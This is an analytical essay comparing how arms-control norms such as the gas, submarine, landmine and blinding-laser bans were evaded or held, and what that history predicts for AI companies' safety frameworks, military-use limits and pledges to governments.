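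OpenAI's reply is weak because the company also said it had no robust way to measure long-range autonomy. It therefore could not be confident that the model lacked this capability, and caution would have favoured the safeguards. Two outside analysts, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, concluded that the text was unambiguous. Their reading implies that OpenAI narrowed the rule when it became inconvenient, while OpenAI's own account implies that it had written a rule that did not match its intent. Nobody independent could decide between the two readings before the model went on sale.

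xAI's rule was more precise. In August 2025 the company said it would not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. Germany made a similar argument in 1915, when it said that a gas cylinder was not a projectile. The exact number made xAI's breach easy to see but did not prevent it. A later xAI model scored 49%, just under the limit.

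The evidence against Google is less clear. Its framework requires new evaluations after a "material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated a reasoning mode called Deep Think, which scored 84.6% on one difficult test, compared with 31.1% for the model Google had already evaluated. Google said the new mode ran on that older model, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had run more safety tests. A week afterwards it released a new model with its own documentation, and Gallagher suspects that Deep Think had been running on this new model all along. If so, Google had tested the model for safety but had not published the results in time.

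Gallagher's organisation campaigns against such practices, so it looks for failures and is unlikely to publicise successes. Even so, all three companies accepted that their rules were binding and argued about what the rules covered.

### Pledges to governments

Companies have also made safety promises directly to governments. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, covering matters such as safety testing, protecting models from theft and labelling AI-generated content. Apple joined in July 2024.

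*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. It then checks for public evidence that each of the 16 companies had met each indicator by the end of 2024. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, Apple lowest with 13%, and the average was 53%. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 companies scored zero.

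The study measures what companies disclosed, which may differ from what they did. Most of the commitments did not require them to publish anything, and a company has good reason not to describe its defences against theft. Apple also had only five months to comply. Some signatories, such as Salesforce and Palantir, are not mainly developers of large models, so parts of the pledge barely applied to them. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry safety group, took the top six places, each scoring at least 60%. The scores show that nobody had arranged to check whether companies kept their promises, but a single set of scores is not enough to tell whether the promises were eroding.

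At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and four more signed up later. GovAI's October 2025 list of organisations with frameworks included only twelve of these 20 signatories, plus one organisation that hadn't signed, so eight signatories still had no framework months after the deadline. xAI met the deadline with a draft that consisted largely of placeholders, and published a fuller version in August. Still, no company had a framework before September 2023, and the pledge probably helped to make them normal.

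The Seoul signatories also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. Anthropic signed this commitment, and the February 2026 revision of its safety framework is hard to reconcile with it. Anthropic could answer that the Seoul text let each company set its own thresholds, but the commitment does little to constrain a company that may move a threshold whenever a model reaches it.

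### Models held back in 2026

The two leading American developers each delayed at least one model in the second half of 2026. If competition were steadily weakening companies' safety commitments, they should have become less willing to delay models as it intensified.

OpenAI acted first, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. On 7 August it also determined that its new Astra models might have reached the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold, the highest in its framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company had paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. It had also begun to monitor far more of its internal work, and the monitoring used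 about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored.

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had been very costly and had delayed its research. In mid-August, much of Astra's training and testing was still paused until the standards were met. A company that only pretended to have standards would probably not have accepted those delays, although the security incident had also given OpenAI a strong reason to act.

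Anthropic provided two pieces of contrary evidence in November. First, it told investors on the 10th that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, "based on what we expect from future models" (Zinner, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026). Anthropic counts the threshold as met if it observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In its example, if a normal year multiplied the effective computing power behind its models by 9, a year at double the rate would multiply it by 81.

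In July, Anthropic narrowed its definition of the threshold, specifying that it would not be met if AI tools were speeding up research dramatically but overall progress was steady or slowing. Four months later, the company still declared the threshold met. This tested the framework, because Karnofsky had said that companies feel pressure to deny crossing thresholds.

The declaration may have come late. METR, an independent evaluator with access to internal data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The declaration also placed less of a burden on Anthropic than it would have under the old policy, and investors may well have read it as good news. Anthropic said the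 day before that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had probably not itself met the threshold. Several duties in the policy depend on whether a particular model is "highly capable", so people could dispute when those duties begin.

On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and alignment. He said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that six weeks was "very substantial" when American rivals are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in StanislavKrym, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, 2026). Anthropic also paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026).

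Nine months after giving up its commitment to pause, partly because it feared falling behind, Anthropic chose to delay while its rivals carried on. This weakens the claim that competition prevents any company from slowing down alone. It does not restore the commitment, because Anthropic decided how long to wait and can decide differently next time. The delay was also brief. Anthropic now waits 14 days before using a new model to help build the next one, while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days (Reuters, cited in Parekh, 2026, *AI*). Parekh adds that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% on the news, so investors evidently did not expect the delay to hurt the company much.

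Some critics want far more than Amodei's plan. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) calls the plan a step in the right direction but thinks that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that the United States could not manage this without an agreement with China.

### Frameworks required by law

Governments have begun to require what the companies had been doing voluntarily. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI places similar obligations on companies that sign it. This is strong evidence that the norm is not simply eroding, since weakening norms do not usually become law.

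However, the laws leave most of the content to the companies, and a company that must obey whatever it publishes has a reason to publish less. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic issued a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher describes this document as much thinner than the voluntary policy, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. In May, OpenAI (2026) published its own legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework, and said some of its internal practices go beyond what the law requires. Both companies can reasonably say that a document a court may enforce needs more cautious wording than a statement of ambitions, but this leaves the more detailed promises outside the law.

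SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a trivial sum for a company that Gallagher says is valued at $730 billion. Gallagher would prefer something like American accounting, where an expert body writes the standards under a federal regulator's oversight. Dean Ball, a policy analyst whom Gallagher cites, considers the law's loose wording a strength because the technology changes too quickly for legislators to specify the right safeguards in advance.

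Although California's law is weak, it lets the state's attorney general sue a developer for not following its published framework. A judge could therefore eventually rule on a dispute like the one over GPT-5.3-Codex, at least if the disputed rule appears in the document the law covers. A developer that materially changes its framework must also publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so it can still weaken its commitments, but it can't lawfully keep the change quiet.

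## What the cases share, where they differ and what they predict

In all of these cases, someone powerful wanted to do what a norm discouraged, and most did so without attacking the norm itself. The table compares their methods. Submarines and nuclear tests have separate rows, as do the gas texts of 1899 and 1925, because their wording differs.

| Case | Route | Wording | Challengers | Legal force | Who monitors | Outcome |
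|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine rule, 1914–1946 | First-mover claim | Precise | Strong: Germany, later Britain and the US | Custom, then treaty | Enemies and neutrals | Navies broke it in two wars; judges narrowed it |
| Nuclear testing, since 2023 | First-mover claim, redefinition | Precise for the US, undefined for Russia and China | Strong: US, Russia, possibly China | Separate moratoria; treaty not in force | Seismic network, spy agencies | No announced explosion, but growing strain |
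| Gas shells, 1899 text | Redefinition, then first-mover claim | Precise about the device | Strong: Germany, then the Allies | Treaty | Nobody | Germany sidestepped it in 1915; both sides broke it by 1916 |
| Tear gas, 1925 text | Redefinition | Vague | Strong: US, later Britain | Treaty, without the US until 1975 | Nobody | US used tear gas in war; a 1993 treaty settled most of the dispute |
| Iraq's gas, 1983–1988 | Partner route | Clear on lethal gas | Iraq, with strong protectors | Treaty without an assistance clause | UN specialists | Five years of breaches, then a stronger treaty |
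| Cluster munitions | Partner route | Precise ban, vague assistance clause | Strong: US, Russia | Treaty, for members only | Campaigners | One member left; transfers and use continue outside |
| Antipersonnel mines | Partner route, first-mover claim, open exit | Precise | Ukraine and five neighbours of Russia, with American help for Ukraine | Treaty, for members only | Campaigners | Five members left; 162 remain |
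| Human control of weapons | Redefinition | Vague | Strong: US, Russia | Mostly political pledges | Nobody | No agreed standard; a narrow core holds |
| Company limits on military use | Redefinition, exceptions for partners, open repeal | Mixed | Strong: the Pentagon | Contracts and usage policies | The company, the press | Three companies loosened theirs; Anthropic refused and lost Pentagon business |
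| Company safety frameworks | First-mover claim, redefinition | Mixed | The companies that wrote them | Pledges, some state law | The company, some outside testers | Looser texts, but some costly delays |

### Whether precise norms break and vague ones bend

Panke and Petersohn predict that strong challengers will abolish a precise norm when circumstances are changing and reinterpret a vague one when circumstances are stable. If "abolish" means the norm disappears, the prediction fails, because governments have not abolished any of the precise weapons bans in the table, although the 1925 Protocol made the 1899 declaration largely redundant.

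The prediction holds better for individual members who want to escape a rule. The Mine Ban Treaty allows no reservations and no exception for self-destructing mines, so the five governments that wanted mines had to leave. Lithuania had to leave the cluster munitions treaty for the same reason. Members who only wanted to keep fighting alongside American forces could stay and argue about the vague wording on assistance. Companies behaved similarly. Google repealed a fairly clear ban on building weapons, and Anthropic repealed its commitment to pause, whereas OpenAI called its rule on misalignment safeguards "ambiguous" and read it narrowly.

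Two cases don't fit even this version. In 1915 Germany reinterpreted an exact declaration by releasing gas from cylinders instead of shells. In 2025 xAI reinterpreted an exact limit on dishonesty by saying it did not apply to a coding model. Both rules were exact about something incidental, a delivery device or a type of product, which left the harm itself outside the rule. A rule that is exact about the harm leaves less room for argument, so a government that wants to cause that harm has to withdraw from the rule, lie or break it openly.

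This refinement comes from the same cases it is supposed to explain, so it needs testing on another, and an older ban provides a partial test. In 1868 European governments renounced small explosive bullets. Britain later developed the dum-dum, a bullet that expanded in the body and caused terrible wounds, and argued that it was lawful because it did not explode. The 1868 text defined the banned mechanism precisely, and Britain switched to a different one, as the refinement would predict.

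The legal-force column does not reliably predict which commitments held. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, reviewed attempts to control weapons from antiquity onwards and concluded that an agreement's legal status has little or no bearing on its success. Navies broke a binding treaty when they sank ships, while the three largest nuclear powers have relied on voluntary promises and gone decades without an announced nuclear explosion. But legal status did affect what happened after a commitment was challenged. The mine ban's members could tell Ukraine that their treaty did not allow suspension, whereas nobody could tell Google that it was legally required to keep its promise.

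The cases give the other theories mixed support. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann worry that endless disputes over how a norm applies turn into disputes over whether it is valid. This happened with Lithuania, and perhaps with Anthropic's commitment to pause, but the four countries that shared Lithuania's reading of the cluster munitions treaty are still members. Percy and Sandholtz are right that norms come back in altered form. They attribute this to the larger structure of rules around each norm, but a company's pledge has very few rules around it. Recovery is also slow. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature more than four years after Iraq's war with Iran ended, which was fast for diplomacy but would span several generations of AI models.

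These cases include only norms that somebody challenged, so they cannot show how often norms erode. The challengers are also strong in nearly every case, so their strength cannot explain why the outcomes differ. Weak challengers probably exist but attract less attention. A perfectly successful attempt to get around a norm through a partner would leave no record, so the known cases may be the clumsy ones. The comparison can show how a challenged norm weakens, but explaining why some norms hold requires studying one that did.

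### The ban on blinding lasers

In October 1995 a conference in Vienna added a protocol on blinding lasers to the CCW, the treaty under which governments now discuss autonomous weapons. *Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (1995) prohibits the use of lasers designed to blind people permanently "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". The second phrase closes the gap that the word "sole" had left in the 1899 gas declaration. The protocol also forbids parties to transfer such lasers to anyone, which rules out direct supply to a partner. By July 2024 it had 110 parties, according to The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law.

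No army has openly adopted blinding as a method of war since 1995, which is a better record than most norms in the table have. But Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* went too far in 2015 when it said that nobody, including states outside the protocol, had ever produced blinding laser weapons or used them in armed conflict. Sellers were advertising two models in early 1995. A 1997 CIA document attributed more than 4,000 Iranian eye injuries to Iraqi lasers in the 1980s and concluded that Iraq had used some of the lasers specifically to cause casualties. In October 2018 Ukraine's border service reported the seventh case since 2014 of Russian-led forces injuring Ukrainians' eyes with lasers, though at least five of the victims recovered almost fully.

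The United States had been one of the ban's main opponents. According to Human Rights Watch, its military lawyers held that blinding soldiers on purpose was legal. In September 1995, after a Pentagon review, Defense Secretary William Perry prohibited the use of lasers for that purpose, so the strongest potential challenger had changed sides before the conference adopted the ban six weeks later. Arkin (1995), in *Vienna meeting sets ban on blinding laser weapons*, called the US decision a stunning reversal of a 22-year-old policy, though he thought the protocol still had loopholes.

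The same conference was also supposed to strengthen the rules on landmines, but it did not finish that task, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute. The delegates, the procedure and the month were the same, so the difference in outcome must come mostly from the weapons. Armies owned millions of mines and relied on them in their plans, whereas hardly any army had a blinding laser and none needed one. Scharre and Lamberth point out that the ban still permits dazzlers, lasers that blind only temporarily, which can put a soldier out of action for long enough to matter.

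Fear that the weapon would spread also helped. The Red Cross told delegates that a blinding laser would cost no more than an ordinary rifle, and experts at one of its meetings had estimated that rich countries would keep their monopoly for 20 or 30 years at most. Military planners could conclude that they would be safer if nobody had the weapon. The Red Cross also ran a campaign with photographs of soldiers blinded by gas in the First World War, which linked lasers to the stigma that gas already carried.

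It is hard to say how much of the restraint is due to the protocol, because armies might have ignored the weapon anyway. The protocol may face a harder test from dazzlers, which it permits. A dazzler used at too short a range can cause lasting eye damage, and the protocol does not cover blinding as a side effect of legitimate use. SeaLight's *Gray Zone Tactics Playbook Laser Dazzling* lists Chinese use of dazzlers against American and Australian aircraft since at least 2018 and against a Philippine resupply escort in February 2023. Laser Wars' *This Is What Laser Warfare Looks Like* reports that more armed forces now want laser rifles.

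Among the AI commitments, the pledge to keep people in charge of nuclear launches looks most like the laser ban. It is narrow, only a few states need to keep it, and a government gives up little by promising that a machine will not start a nuclear war. Drones that find their own targets are the opposite case, because armies already want them badly and jamming makes human-supervised drones less useful every year.

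### Where the comparison with AI fails

A state needs other states' agreement to change a treaty and usually has to give notice before leaving one. A company can rewrite its own policy quickly and without outside agreement, so a change that looks like erosion may be an ordinary revision.

Company pledges are also too new for breaking them to carry much stigma. Scharre and Lamberth trace the revulsion against gas to ancient prohibitions on poison, whereas the oldest safety framework dates from September 2023, and few people outside the field would recognise a violation of one. AI companies also lack the fear of retaliation that, in Scharre and Lamberth's view, restrains armies more than disapproval does. An army that uses gas can be gassed in return, but when a company weakens its safeguards, its rivals can only weaken theirs, and most of the harm falls on the public.

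Technology changes faster than the written rules in both fields, but the gap is much wider in AI. It took 16 years for someone to find the loophole in the 1899 declaration, while xAI found the one in its own rule within a week.

The small number of leading companies should make agreement easier, because Scharre and Lamberth find that arms control succeeds more often when only a few parties have to cooperate. They also find that it gets harder as a technology spreads, and anyone can download the weights of an open model. A few companies could therefore hold back the most capable systems for a while, but they could not stop others from catching up.

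Finally, a legislature can turn a company's pledge into law, as California has begun to do, but no legislature can do the same with the pledges of sovereign states. If a company drops a promise because a law now requires the same thing, the norm has grown stronger, even though the change would appear as a loss in a list of broken promises.

Researchers disagree about how much these differences matter. Lena Trabucco, a military law scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, argues that the 1899 ban on expanding bullets was fragile because nobody enforced it and colonial powers said it applied only to wars between Europeans. The ban on chemical weapons, she argues, grew strong once it had inspectors and near-universal condemnation of the weapons. She sees four obstacles to repeating that success with autonomous weapons: the weapons have no agreed definition, their software has civilian uses,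 the major powers are rivals, and algorithms leave few physical traces for inspectors to find. She says bans usually collapse once a technology becomes central to military power, but she still wants governments to act before a catastrophe.

Scharre and Lamberth count the expanding-bullet ban among the more successful weapons bans, although it has no formal inspections. A surgeon can recognise what kind of bullet made a wound, so armies could check on each other without inspectors. But nobody can tell from a crater whether a person or a program chose the target. That makes Trabucco's fourth obstacle the most serious, and it explains why the bullet ban's success is a poor guide to autonomous weapons.

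Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, defend the comparison with nuclear weapons while conceding much of this. Under a 1987 treaty, inspectors measured neutron emissions to distinguish a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable instrument exists for an AI model. Fujimoto and Benz suggest limiting the computing power that goes into military AI, which inspectors might be able to measure, but it is still a hypothesis that computing power tracks danger closely enough in military systems. They also report the contrary view that transparency can expose a country's weaknesses to its enemies. Their most worrying precedent is the Biological Weapons Convention, which has never gained a formal verification system, partly because, as with AI, private firms do much of the research and most of it has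 peaceful uses.

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics object to the analogy because AI is a general-purpose technology, private companies lead it and software is hard to detect. Hatz replies that much of the literature does not depend on a close similarity between AI and nuclear technology. History can supply concepts, widen the range of policies people are willing to discuss, and warn of mistakes. For example, the Soviet Union rejected a 1946 American plan for international control of atomic energy because it seemed designed to lock in America's lead.

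Her defence works for concepts but only partly for warnings, because a warning from a very different field may be about the wrong danger. Most of the critics' objections concern whether an AI treaty would work. They have less force against the claim that a company and a navy can make the same excuse, because "our rival went first" doesn't depend on the technology.

### Three predictions

The weapons cases support a different forecast for each kind of AI commitment.

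| Commitment | Likeliest route | Sign that it is happening | Result that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State pledges on human control | Redefinition | A government admits that a weapon picked its own human targets and says that choosing the area was human control | By the end of 2028, the US, Russia or China accepts a rule that forces it to withdraw a weapon it already uses |
| Company limits on military use | Redefinition by the customer | New contracts keep the words "surveillance" and "autonomous weapons" but let law or Pentagon policy define them | By the end of 2027, two leading suppliers have Pentagon contracts with limits stricter than the law that they can enforce |
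| Company safety frameworks | First-mover claim, usually as a forecast | A company loosens a safeguard or raises a threshold and cites a rival's model or likely behaviour | A rival releases a comparable model with clearly weaker safeguards, and the other leading companies keep theirs for a year |

State pledges are likely to change gradually. Bode and Huelss expect the step-by-step development of these weapons to move people further from decisions about force, and each step will look small beside the one before. The first examples will probably come from wars fought by partners. The forecast would also be wrong if the Pentagon simply repealed its directive, because that would be an open exit rather than a gradual change. The nuclear pledges should hold for the same reasons the laser ban has held.

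The forecast about military customers is the most likely of the three to prove right, because OpenAI, xAI and reportedly Google have already signed contracts of roughly this kind. If Congress wrote Anthropic's two limits into law, the test would end without a result.

Safety frameworks are the hardest case to predict. The delays of 2026 count against the simple view that companies just race each other, but they were short, and each company chose its own delay. If a company refused to loosen its safeguards for a whole year while a careless rival took its customers, that would be much stronger evidence that the norm restrains companies.

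### Remedies and what they cost

The obvious remedy for the partner route is an assistance clause, which Iraq's suppliers did not face. But a strict clause can keep important states away, and American officials cited the Mine Ban Treaty's clause as a reason for not joining. When President Biden copied that clause into a voluntary pledge, the pledge held for 29 months. Enforcing an assistance clause also requires finding out what happens to weapons after delivery. The Global Observatory's *Weapons without Consequences* (2025) says that the leading arms exporters lack effective systems for this, despite their large intelligence services. Even good monitoring is useless if nobody objects to the harm it reveals, and Article 36's *Ending the Normalisation of Civilian Harm from Explosive Weapons* observes that governments go quiet when an ally is responsible.

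An AI company can write a similar clause into its contracts with cloud providers and software vendors. To enforce the clause, the company needs some view of how customers use the model, and armed forces will not allow that on a classified network. Microsoft was able to cut off an Israeli unit because Microsoft ran the servers. A company that insists on that kind of control will lose some military customers to one that doesn't.

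A rule is harder to evade through redefinition when it names the harm. The Chemical Weapons Convention covers any toxic chemical used to kill, so it covers a frog poison without an amendment. Lieber Institute's *How Lessons Learned from the CCW Can Help Guide the Regulation* similarly recommends prohibiting a specific design feature of autonomous weapons, as another CCW protocol does for fragments that X-rays cannot detect. That works if the feature causes the harm. A ban on weapons that select people as targets would meet this condition better than a ban on "full autonomy", which engineers could avoid by adding a button for a human to press.

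A rule about harm requires somebody to judge each case, as inspectors must with tear gas. Safety frameworks already define many thresholds by what a model could help people do, and Anthropic found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed one. A rule about harm therefore closes loopholes only if someone other than the company decides the doubtful cases.

A competitor clause invites claims that the other side moved first, so it should require independently verified evidence. The law of reprisal requires a real breach, but in 1915 and 1939 no one could check the facts before both sides had escalated. Inspections might have settled the American accusation about Lop Nur, but they weren't available. Where inspectors had access, they worked fairly quickly. OPCW laboratories confirmed tear gas in a Ukrainian trench about two months after the attack.

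AI has an advantage here because an outside tester can buy access to a rival's released model and try to get past its filters within days. But the tester cannot see how the rival guards against theft or monitors its staff without the rival's consent. A company that waited for confirmation would lose some weeks of sales, and it might have to keep its stronger safeguards indefinitely if the rival refused to cooperate.

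A notice period gives other members time to respond to an exit, though it does not stop one. During the mine ban's six months, other members urged the five governments to reconsider, without success. The rule that a country at war cannot leave kept Ukraine legally bound, but it also gave Ukraine's neighbours a reason to leave before any war began. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) proposes four months' notice for a treaty that caps the computing power used to train AI. That is about the shortest time in which anyone has built a leading data centre, so members could see an outsider catching up and still leave in time to stay ahead. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a sample of 86 international agreements.

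Four months' notice would be too long for a single company, whose lead over competitors may be no longer than that. California requires a developer to publish a weakened framework within 30 days of changing it. Requiring 30 days' notice before the change would do a company little harm except in a real emergency, and would give its staff, customers and regulators a chance to object while it could still change its mind.

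Outside monitors help against every route, but only if someone acts on what they find. Within months of Iran's complaint, UN specialists established that Iranian soldiers were being gassed, but the attacks continued for four more years. Monitors are also easy to defund. *Advancing Humanitarian Disarmament* (Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic, 2026) reports that funding for humanitarian groups fell by more than 30% between 2024 and 2025, which made it harder for campaigners to document harm and check compliance with the weapons treaties. Most evaluators of AI models also can work inside a company only as long as it lets them. A law could give them a right of access, but companies would then have to trust outsiders with the secrets they most want to keep from each other.
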